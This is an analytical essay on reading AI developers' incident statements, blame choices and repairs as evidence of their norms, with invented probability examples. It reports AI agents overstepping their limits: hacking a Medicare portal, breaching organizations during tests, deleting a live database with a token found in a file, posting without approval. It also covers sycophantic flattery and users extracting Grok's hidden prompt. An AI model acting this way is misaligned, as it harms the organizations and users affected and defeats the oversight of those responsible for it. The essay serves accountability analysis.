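A developer's statement about an incident is more informative when observers can compare its date with when the developer learned of the incident. Observers can do this for OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website because a minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models have. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of old training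 and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that by September 24 the government had made the breach public and the prime minister was criticizing OpenAI's response.

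The email came 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done, which is evidence about how it monitored its agents. For at least the last 29 days, it knew and did not tell the agency. Only the second period is evidence about whether it had a rule of promptly informing the organizations its agents harm.

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of developers with such a rule would still take a month the first time because they were checking the facts, and that 70% of developers without it would take that long. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, so taking a month lowers the probability that the developer had the rule from 50% to about 22%. An apology that every developer would make doesn't change that probability.

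OpenAI apologized in a blog post in late September and again on October 6, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. His testimony combined several of Benoit's strategies. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he opened with an apology, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and listed new precautions.

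His explanations for the delay are more useful than the apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The choice of a technical inbox fits the second explanation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog summary of press coverage, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach. That counts against OpenAI only if Altman knew about the breach by then.

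Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". This is fairly good evidence that in August OpenAI had no clear rule about notifying victims, since a company with one would be unlikely to say this. It is not conclusive, because inexperience is a more sympathetic explanation for a delay than a decision to wait.

The email is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without it. Saying nothing would have spared OpenAI a national scandal, so a developer that cared only about its reputation would have been tempted to stay silent. But OpenAI sent the email while outsiders were already examining its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it may have expected the Australian breach to come out anyway.

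OpenAI's record elsewhere is mixed. After its agents hijacked a German wiki, it discussed the incident publicly only once Reuters had run a story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The EU's AI Act sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents and a two-day deadline for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders can't work out the delay as they can for Medicare.

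Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected organizations even before it fully understands an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That speed is consistent with a new rule, but it is weaker evidence of one because Australian politicians and reporters were watching OpenAI closely when it sent the alert.

### When a statement can bind the developer

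Some false statements have consequences for the developer that makes them, so it would be wrong to dismiss everything developers say as empty talk. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges, among other things, that the company's statements misled consumers and the public, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports a more specific allegation: OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but made only 27 public.

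No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it had acted thoroughly and transparently, and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the major AI labs have. If the numbers are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of what it told officials with the power to investigate.

Securities law can also make a false statement expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues describe settlements in which the SEC charged companies with presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred. Facebook paid $100 million over the misuse of user data, and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million over a data breach. Silence is safer because investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a company to say little and keep it vague. A company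 takes a risk when it makes a specific claim that could prove false, such as a date or a number of affected customers, so observers can give that claim more weight than a general assurance.

How much risk depends on the chance of exposure. A false statement pays if

gain from the statement > probability of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a false assurance is worth $10 million to a developer and exposure would cost it $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss is $20 million and the developer does better to tell the truth. At 5%, the expected loss is $5 million and lying is more profitable. Customers can test whether a product now has a separate production database, so a false claim about that would soon come out. They can't check how many incidents a developer found in its own logs, so the law does much less to deter false claims about that number.

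The risk of future embarrassment also gives developers a reason to keep their promises. Kwon's promise to notify organizations early required nothing of OpenAI on the day he made it, and it was weak evidence then. But it is on the parliamentary record, and the next organization that hears from OpenAI a month late can quote it. A promise with a testable standard becomes more informative each time the developer could break it and doesn't.

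### Pauses and shelved releases as costly signals

A developer can also try to prove that it has a norm by sending a *costly signal*, an act that is more expensive for a developer without the norm than for one with it. The economist Michael Spence showed in his 1973 work on education and hiring that a signal needs this difference in cost to work. If a month's delay costs every developer $100 million, it doesn't show which developers have the norm.

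In an invented example, a developer with the norm loses 30 units by pausing training, and a developer without it loses 80. The first loses less because it values avoiding harm and would have wanted the time for safety work anyway. If a reputation for caution is worth 50 units, only the developer with the norm pauses, so the pause shows which developer has it. But if regulators are threatening to intervene and the reputation is worth 100 units, both developers pause, and even an act that involves a large loss no longer shows which one has the norm.

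Pressure was high in the summer and autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. On its face, this is strong evidence that a norm against agents exceeding their authorized scope guides OpenAI's decisions, since the company shelved a model over that behavior.

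Other motives could have led to the same decision. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions, so the model may simply have been a bad product. Another public incident would have brought more lawsuits and investigations. The delay was also less damaging than it might have been, because OpenAI had begun rolling out the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier.

Suppose that 40% of developers with a norm about staying in scope would shelve such a model, and that 10% of those without the norm would do so when under no outside pressure. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing a developer shelve the model would raise the probability that it has the norm from 50% to 80%. If legal and commercial pressure leads 30% of developers without the norm to shelve the model too, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the probability rises only to 57%. Finding out whether OpenAI's staff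 kept using the model internally could help separate the motives. A company worried mainly about customers and lawsuits could allow internal use, but one that enforces limits on scope would restrict it too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced at the end of August that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In these environments, a model learns by trial and error on simulated tasks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The pause covered only part of its training, so it was less disruptive than a full stop. Any developer whose models kept breaking into other companies during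 tests would also have had legal reasons to suspend the tests. The pause is therefore good evidence that Anthropic wanted the breaches to end, but only modest evidence about the rules it applies when its agents exceed their scope without causing harm.

OpenAI's search for past incidents may be a better signal than either. According to Information Age, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 dedicated processors, and had informed more than 100 organizations about incidents. A developer that mainly wanted to limit its liability would have had reason to search less thoroughly, or not to tell organizations that had noticed nothing. Lawyers may still have wanted the review, since a company facing investigations needs to know what investigators might find. The organizations can confirm that they received a notice, so part of the claim can be checked.

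### The incentive to dramatize an incident

Developers sometimes benefit from making their incidents look impressive, although the discussion so far assumes they want them to look small. A model that can break into a well-defended system is evidently capable, and capability attracts customers and investors. OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face attack named "a highly capable, internal-only research model" as the main driver. Kwon, speaking in Sydney to legislators who were considering new rules, played down the sophistication of the Medicare breach. These were different incidents and both descriptions may be accurate, but each suited its audience.

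Statements that sound frank can be hard to interpret. People tend to believe an admission because it seems to go against the speaker's interest, but an account of an agent outwitting its test environment may not, since it can also advertise the developer's technology. Admissions are more credible when they include embarrassing details that don't advertise the technology. For example, OpenAI conceded that it should have told Australia sooner, and a month's delay in sending an email doesn't make its model look powerful.

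Shelving a release can also serve as advertising if it suggests to people that the next model is almost too powerful to sell. Advertising is a less convincing motive in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the news came from a press report about failed tests, and the reported failure, that the model did not reliably stay within its limits, would appeal to few business customers.

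## Blaming an employee, a user, a partner or the AI itself

Most incidents, like the Replit deletion, have several causes, and the one a developer chooses to blame is evidence about its norms. Blaming an employee implies that the company forbids what the employee did, and blaming the user implies that the AI behaved acceptably. But blaming somebody else also protects the developer's reputation, so developers without any relevant norm do it too.

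### xAI's two explanations

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on his social network X. In February and again in May 2025, somebody changed Grok's *system prompt*, the standing text instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user's message. Both changes suited Musk's interests or opinions, and xAI disowned both.

The February change came to light within days of Grok 3's release. Users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and had it print its instructions. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without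 asking anyone for confirmation and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". eWeek adds that, by his account, the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that code reviewers had missed the change.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary or a photograph of a dog with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim that Musk has promoted. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted a statement late on May 15. The statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt, that the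 change violated xAI's policies and values, and that the code review process "was circumvented". xAI also promised reforms, including publishing its prompts.

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the explanation | Babuschkin, in posts on X | xAI's official account |
| Content of the change | Babuschkin confirmed the text users had found | "a specific response on a political topic"; xAI did not release the text |
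| Who made it | An unnamed employee, formerly of OpenAI | Not stated |
| Motive | To help, after negative posts | Not stated |
| Why review failed | Reviewers missed the change | Somebody got around the process; xAI did not say how |
| Musk's part | "Elon was not involved at any point" | Not mentioned |
| Consequences for the person | Not stated | Not stated |

The May incident was far more conspicuous, yet xAI said less about it, and its statement does not name South Africa. The February account was not fully open either. Babuschkin said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts visible, but The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this instruction was only meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

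### Where the "rogue employee" came from

xAI's May statement never says that an employee made the change. It comes closest when it promises checks so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". The phrase "rogue employee" appeared in Grok's own posts, one of which said that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission".

CNN nevertheless began its report by attributing the phrase to the company. Newsday (2025) wrote that "an employee at xAI" had made the change, while Cheddar, in much the same article, wrote that someone had and "the company didn't say who". An article preserved in the AI Incident Database presented the statement as a story about "a mysterious rogue employee". Even in February, when xAI did blame an employee, the word "rogue" was Fortune's paraphrase. Babuschkin's tone was milder: "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes."

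An observer who blames a "rogue employee" assumes that the company's leaders did not want the change. "Unauthorized" is vaguer because it doesn't specify whose authorization was missing. If an executive had told an engineer to edit the prompt overnight and skip the review, the edit would have broken xAI's written procedure even though someone in charge had approved it. No public evidence shows that this happened, but the statement doesn't rule it out.

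Grok's posts don't help settle who was responsible. When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether the culprit was Musk, Grok answered that he wouldn't need to "sneak around like some intern", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of its developer's personnel or change logs. CNN also notes that Grok made its "rogue employee" remark in reply to xAI's own post.

### Three explanations that fit the statement

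xAI's wording is compatible with at least three accounts of what happened:

- An unapproved act. Somebody changed the prompt without permission, and xAI's leaders would have refused it.
- A tolerated act. Nobody ordered the change, but staff had learned that edits favorable to Musk would pass without questions.
- A disowned act. Somebody with authority wanted the change, and the company rejected it after it drew ridicule.

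They have different implications for two operative norms. One is a content norm about whether xAI may tilt Grok's answers toward its owner's views. The other is a change norm about who may alter the system and with whose approval.

| | Content norm | Change norm | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved act | xAI forbids the tilt | Review is compulsory, but a person can evade it | Other edits went through review; managers were surprised and imposed a penalty |
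| Tolerated act | xAI objects only when the public notices | Review is optional for welcome edits | Many earlier edits skipped review, and nobody objected |
| Disowned act | xAI wants the tilt but not the publicity | Leaders may override review | A message requesting the edit; the same slant returns by another route |

xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized does little to show whether the act was unapproved, tolerated or disowned. Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and xAI would call the change unauthorized in 90% of unapproved cases, 80% of tolerated cases and 70% of disowned cases. The statement then moves the probabilities to 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%. Now suppose a change log also shows a habit of skipping review, which would exist in 20%, 80% and 40% of those cases respectively. The probabilities become 16%, 58% and 25%. These figures are invented,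 but they illustrate how much more an internal record could help than the public explanation.

Some outside evidence suggests that the February change was more likely a tolerated act than a lone employee defying a firm rule. Shortly before the change came to light, Grok had told users that Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder, xAI responded with a prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases. Babuschkin called Grok's answer a "really terrible and bad failure" and did not disown the fix. An employee who had watched the company fix one embarrassing answer with a quick edit could reasonably have thought another would be welcome. Babuschkin's description of the motive for the February change fits this explanation well.

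The direction of the two edits is weaker evidence than it looks, because employees may share Musk's opinions or want to please him. If unapproved edits were equally likely to favor or oppose his views, both would favor him 25% of the time. If 80% of unapproved edits favored him, both would do so 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio supporting an explanation under which every such edit favors him is therefore 4 in the first case and only about 1.6 in the second. Reporters may also take more interest in a chatbot that repeats its owner's views than in one that contradicts him.

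The slant, or something like it, did return by another route. The day after Babuschkin announced the reversal, Grok told Fortune that "Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". By April 13, The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name Musk or Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, even when it rephrased the question. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted xAI's statement that the prompt had not changed, and suggested that the company might be steering Grok by further training or other means. When somebody asked for openness about such methods, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The tests make it more likely that xAI accepted the tilt, but a change in the sources Grok searched could also have softened its answers, and one outlet's screenshots can't rule that out.

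The prompts xAI openly adopted later are also relevant to the content norm. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from a research organization, using the different system prompts xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the changes favored conservative positions, and some followed complaints by Musk. By July 11, according to the results quoted in FlowingData (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right, and about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. This is good evidence that xAI permitted political adjustment of Grok in the summer of 2025, but poor evidence about who edited the prompt in May, since a company can allow approved adjustments and still object to an unapproved one.

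The public record of the May incident is consistent with all three explanations. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday that Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever she asked, so somebody had probably hard-coded the reply and botched it. This supports xAI's claim that a deliberate edit caused the replies, but either an eager employee or an impatient executive could have botched the edit. Access records from that night and the messages that preceded the edit would help much more in identifying who made it.

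xAI did not answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone. That silence means little, because employers rarely discuss discipline in public.

### A true explanation still exposes weak controls

If both of xAI's explanations are entirely true, an employee was able to add a sentence naming the company's owner to Grok's instructions in February without reviewers noticing. In May, somebody was able to bypass review in the middle of the night and change what Grok told the public. Users discovered both changes. So whichever explanation is correct, xAI did not effectively require a second person to approve edits to the prompt. An observer can be much more confident about that than about the content norm.

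Software teams have long had simple ways to enforce a review requirement. A system can block edits from going live until a second person approves them, and can record who makes exceptions. A written procedure that nobody enforces is only a stated norm. According to VentureBeat, a former xAI engineer publicly asked in February whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, and somebody did so three months later.

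Babuschkin said of the February incident that "the system is working as it should". He presumably meant that open prompts had let users catch the mistake, which is true. But this treats the public as the final reviewer, after the change has gone live. It also works only for changes that users can see, and nobody outside xAI can print out the effect of further training the way they printed the prompt.

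A company that cares about change control could overlook a gap once, but a second failure of the same kind, after a public embarrassment, is harder to explain as an oversight. The May statement refers to an "existing" review process, so xAI may have tightened its procedure after February, but someone could evidently still bypass it.

### What investigators found behind similar claims

Companies blamed individuals for wrongdoing long before they had chatbots, and in some well-known cases investigators later tested the claim.

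In January 2007 a British court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the News of the World, for intercepting voicemail messages. The newspaper's executives told Parliament that he had acted alone, and he became known as the "rogue reporter". In 2011 a parliamentary committee published a letter from 2007 in which Goodman, contesting his dismissal, claimed that other staff had done the same and that the practice was openly discussed in editorial meetings. Lawsuits and a new police investigation produced more evidence. The newspaper closed, and in 2014 a jury convicted its former editor, Andy Coulson, of conspiring to intercept voicemails.

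Volkswagen abandoned its denial sooner. Michael Horn, who ran its American business, told Congress in October 2015 that installing software to cheat emissions tests had not been a corporate decision, and blamed "a couple of software engineers". Engineers had written the software, but in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and admitted in an agreed statement of facts that supervisors had approved the software and helped to conceal it.

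The French bank Société Générale had a better case for blaming an employee. In January 2008 it announced a loss of €4.9 billion and attributed it to one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden enormous unauthorized positions. Kerviel said that his superiors had known, but the courts convicted him and upheld his prison sentence. The banking regulator also fined the bank €4 million for serious failures in its controls. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million, because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

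All three companies blamed one or a few individuals, and an outsider could not have told from their initial wording which claim would hold up. The evidence that tested the claims came from documents and testimony that the companies did not choose to publish, and it took time to emerge. The control failures at Société Générale were officially confirmed within six months, but more than four years passed between Goodman's sentence and the collapse of the "rogue reporter" account. The fact that nobody has disproved xAI's explanation so far is therefore only weak evidence that it is true.

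We can't infer from these cases how often companies falsely blame an employee, because the press covers the exposure of a false claim but usually drops a true one. In a hypothetical set of 100 such claims, 80 are true and 20 are false. If half of the false ones become famous scandals and 5% of the true ones become famous for some other reason, 10 of the 14 famous cases will involve false claims. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that 71% of the claims were false, when the true figure is 20%. Kerviel's case is an exception that people remember because the loss was so large.

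### When the company blames the user

Developers can also blame the person who was using the AI. Amazon did so after the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud division, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

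Amazon published a rebuttal saying the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the incident interrupted only one service, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. The company also told reporters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an AI agent had made it.

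The "user" here was an Amazon engineer, working with Amazon's agent on Amazon's systems, so blaming the user moved responsibility from one part of the company to another. The two explanations are also compatible, because excessive permissions let the agent delete the system and the agent chose to delete it. The interruption required both. By describing the permissions as the cause and the agent as incidental, Amazon treated the deletion as something Kiro was entitled to do with its access.

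Blaming access controls is weak evidence that Amazon holds a norm under which an agent may do whatever its permissions allow, and people are responsible for setting them correctly. This norm resembles the environment norm in the Replit case. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and a seller would rather have customers worry about their settings than about its product, so it has a reason to blame access controls even without that norm. If 85% of developers with the norm and 70% of those without it would blame access controls, developers with the norm are only about 1.2 times as likely to do so.

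Amazon's repairs could be more informative. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon added "numerous safeguards" but never published its internal report on the cause. New limits on engineers' permissions would fit the permission norm. If Amazon also changed Kiro to ask before deleting a live system, it evidently thought the agent's choice was part of the problem, even if its press statement said otherwise. The claim about the frequency of mistakes is harder to assess because Amazon gave no rates for either kind of tool.

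Meta had a more complicated incident in March 2026, which The Information reconstructed from internal messages and an incident report. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without approval. The advice was wrong, and when somebody followed it, sensitive company and user data became visible to unauthorized employees for about two hours. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second most serious category (Sumsub, 2026).

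The agent published something nobody had approved, and an employee acted on its advice without checking enough. These failures concern different norms. Meta stressed the employee's part in its comments to the press. A spokesperson told The Verge that the employee dealing with the agent was "fully aware" that it was automated, and that nobody had mishandled user data. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), divides the blame between the AI, which supplied inaccurate information, and human action, which made the error possible.

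An outsider can't tell from any of this whether Meta objects to an agent posting without permission. The SEV1 rating doesn't show this either, since it may reflect only the exposed data. How Meta treats harmless unapproved posts would be better evidence, but such cases rarely become public.

Meta's reassurance also depends on what "mishandled" means. If unauthorized employees could see user data for two hours, the word must mean something narrower than "exposed", such as copied or misused. Without the leaked report, readers would have had little reason to question Meta's wording.

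### When a partner or several suppliers share the blame

Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the security-related abilities of AI models. Anthropic described the tests as misconfigured. A faulty test setup explains how a model could reach real targets instead of simulated ones, but not what the developer expects a model to do if it comes across signs that a target is real. A developer might hold that the model should stop and report, or that keeping tests away from the outside world is entirely the tester's job.

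A developer that has a partner run a test still chooses the partner, decides which safeguards to remove from the model and can ask for live monitoring. An accurate account of the partner's mistake therefore does not show what the developer required of the partner. The contract would help show this, as would any change to the terms of later tests. A developer that now insists on monitoring such tests itself accepts more responsibility than one that only asks the partner to correct its settings.

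Blame is somewhat more credible when it falls on a named company such as Irregular, which has a reputation to defend and could contradict an unfair account. The unnamed employee at xAI had no such opportunity. However, a testing firm that depends on AI developers for its income may prefer not to argue with one in public.

More parties share responsibility when an agent is assembled from several companies' products. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud provider (a string of characters that works like a password) in an unrelated file and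 used it to delete a storage volume that contained the live database.

This resembles the payroll example, except that the damage was visible. At least four parties could have prevented or limited the loss.

| Party | A change that would have helped | Norm that the change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train the model not to use credentials it merely finds | A model stays within the access people gave it |
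| Cursor | Make the agent ask before any destructive command | A person approves what can't be undone |
| The cloud provider | Restrict what one token can delete and keep backups well apart | No single credential can destroy the data and its copies |
| PocketOS | Keep the token out of files the agent could read | An agent sees only what its task requires |

Each party could truthfully say that the deletion depended on somebody else's failure, so observers can infer very little about a party's own norms from such a statement. They can infer no more from silence, since any of the four might reasonably wait for another to speak. They can learn more when a party changes its own product even though it could have left the matter to the others. For example, a confirmation step before every deletion would slow down customers who bought the agent for its speed, so Cursor would have a commercial reason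 not to add one.

The division of labor also limits what an observer can infer from each repair. Cursor can block commands but, like Replit, cannot retrain Anthropic's model. If Cursor added a block and Anthropic said nothing, an observer would learn something about Cursor's norm for destructive commands but almost nothing about Anthropic's norm for handling credentials its model finds.

### When the AI gets the blame

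Calling an agent "rogue" blames the AI, which has no lawyer and no reputation to protect. Brinsa objects that the word describes an alarming event without explaining how the system got the power to cause harm. At PocketOS, that explanation would include the token in the file and the cloud provider's deletion rules.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made a broader objection at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. According to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he said he would resist descriptions of agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He suggested that the developers who instruct agents would be liable for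 harm, and that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reported the remarks as a warning that human operators are accountable.

Ferguson also claimed that reviews of audit trails had shown that agents described as beyond human control were carrying out instructions they had been given. This can be true but misleading, because an agent can pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody instructed. Somebody at PocketOS had given the agent a task, but by Brinsa's account the agent itself decided to fix the credential problem, and nobody had told it to delete the database. The agents in METR's 44 incidents also acted against their users' intentions. A developer can be fully responsible for such conduct without having asked for it.

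An observer of norms needs to separate the legal question of who should pay from the questions of what the developer told the agent and which limits it set on how the agent could carry out the task. Only the latter concern the developer's rules. The explanations "it followed instructions" and "it went rogue" both leave out those limits.

Ferguson's position leaves some cases unclear even in law. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson, as a commissioner two years earlier, dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that penalizing the developer of a multipurpose tool because third parties could misuse it stretched the agency's authority. The two positions are consistent if whoever gives the instruction is responsible, which would be the customer in the Rytr case and the developer when its own agents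 break out of a test. At PocketOS, though, a customer gave the task to an agent that others had built and trained. Zweifel-Keegan adds that consumer protection liability extends to what agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not.

Blaming the AI can accidentally reveal a norm. A developer that says its agent "exceeded its authorized scope" has acknowledged that a scope exists, and outsiders can ask what it was and who set it. Amazon, by saying "not AI", denied that its agent broke any rule, so it acknowledged no limit for outsiders to ask about. But the choice between these descriptions also depends on the law. If regulators adopt Ferguson's view, calling an agent rogue will do little to protect developers, and their lawyers will have reason to blame users, employees or partners instead. Developers could then change whom they blame without changing how they train or restrict their agents.

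## Repairs that stop the symptom, and how repeat tests expose them

The changes a developer makes to its product are usually better evidence of its norms than whom it blames, because outsiders can test whether the product behaves differently. But a developer can often end a scandal with a *symptom fix*, a repair that stops the observed misbehavior without removing its cause. Anyone who then repeats the request that led to the scandal will get a reassuring answer.

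### Five levels of repair

In the earlier example, an agent used an administrator's saved password to read a payroll folder. If the case became public, the developer could intervene at five levels.

| Level | Repair in the payroll case | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A filter removes salary figures from the agent's answers | The agent still uses the password and opens the folder |
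| System prompt | A new line tells the agent not to use passwords it finds | The model's tendency to work around obstacles, which may prevail in a long or unusual task |
| Tools and permissions | The developer moves saved passwords out of the agent's reach | The agent may use the next credential that somebody leaves lying around |
| Training | The developer trains the model to stop and ask when it lacks access | Misbehavior in situations unlike the training examples |
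| Release review | Somebody tests each new model with planted passwords and can block its release | The agent that customers already use |

An output filter is weak evidence that a developer forbids the access, because a developer that only wants the complaints to end would install one too. A filter is stronger evidence of a norm when the output is itself the harm, as with sexual images of children.

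A developer can edit a system prompt or reverse the edit in minutes, so an edit doesn't show much commitment. If the developer publishes the prompt, though, outsiders can read what it wanted the model to do on a given day.

Restricting an agent's permissions protects best against a particular kind of damage, because it works even if the model ignores its instructions. But outsiders can learn little from a restriction like Replit's separate databases about how the developer wants an agent to use the access it still has.

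Retraining changes the model's own tendencies. It costs more than the other technical repairs and can break behavior that worked before, so a developer that retrains probably objects to the conduct itself. But outsiders rarely see retraining, and a company that rents its model from another developer can't retrain it.

A new release review does not fix the model already in use, but it can be the strongest evidence of a norm, because the developer has to delay a product when the review goes badly. A developer without the norm has little reason to accept such delays. However, it could still announce a review and then overrule it, and outsiders would not see this.

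A shallow repair is sometimes the right one. When somebody added a line about South Africa to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, deleting the line removed the direct cause of the strange replies, and retraining Grok would have achieved nothing. The review process that let the line through needed a separate repair. An observer has to know the cause of an incident to judge whether a repair addressed it, which is one reason for root-cause investigations like those METR urged after the Hugging Face attack.

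### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

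OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers using *reward signals* and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

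The Sunday prompt edit could not fix that cause. The rollback withdrew the model trained with the new signals, but it didn't change how OpenAI would train the next one. In its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine "core training techniques" as well as system prompts. The later post calls the thumbs data "often useful" and lists improvements to testing, approval and communication, but does not say that OpenAI removed the signal. Keeping it may have been reasonable if OpenAI gave it less weight, but an outsider who tested ChatGPT in May 2025 would have been testing the old model and could not have found out what OpenAI did with the signal. The old model may also have been sycophantic, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

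OpenAI's account of its decision to release the update is better evidence of its norms than either repair. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The ordinary tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. In April 2025, then, OpenAI had a stated norm against sycophancy that its release process did not enforce. This is different from knowingly choosing flattery, because the testers had complained about tone and style, not sycophancy.

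OpenAI said it would now let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when the ratings looked good. If a retest found no flattery in the restored model, outsiders still would not know whether OpenAI was doing this. They would learn more by testing later models, especially ones that OpenAI had again trained on user ratings.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the first weekend of July 2025, an update to Grok's system prompt told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well supported. On Tuesday, July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Within hours that day, xAI removed the instruction from the prompt, began deleting the posts and said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also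 switched off Grok's replies that evening.

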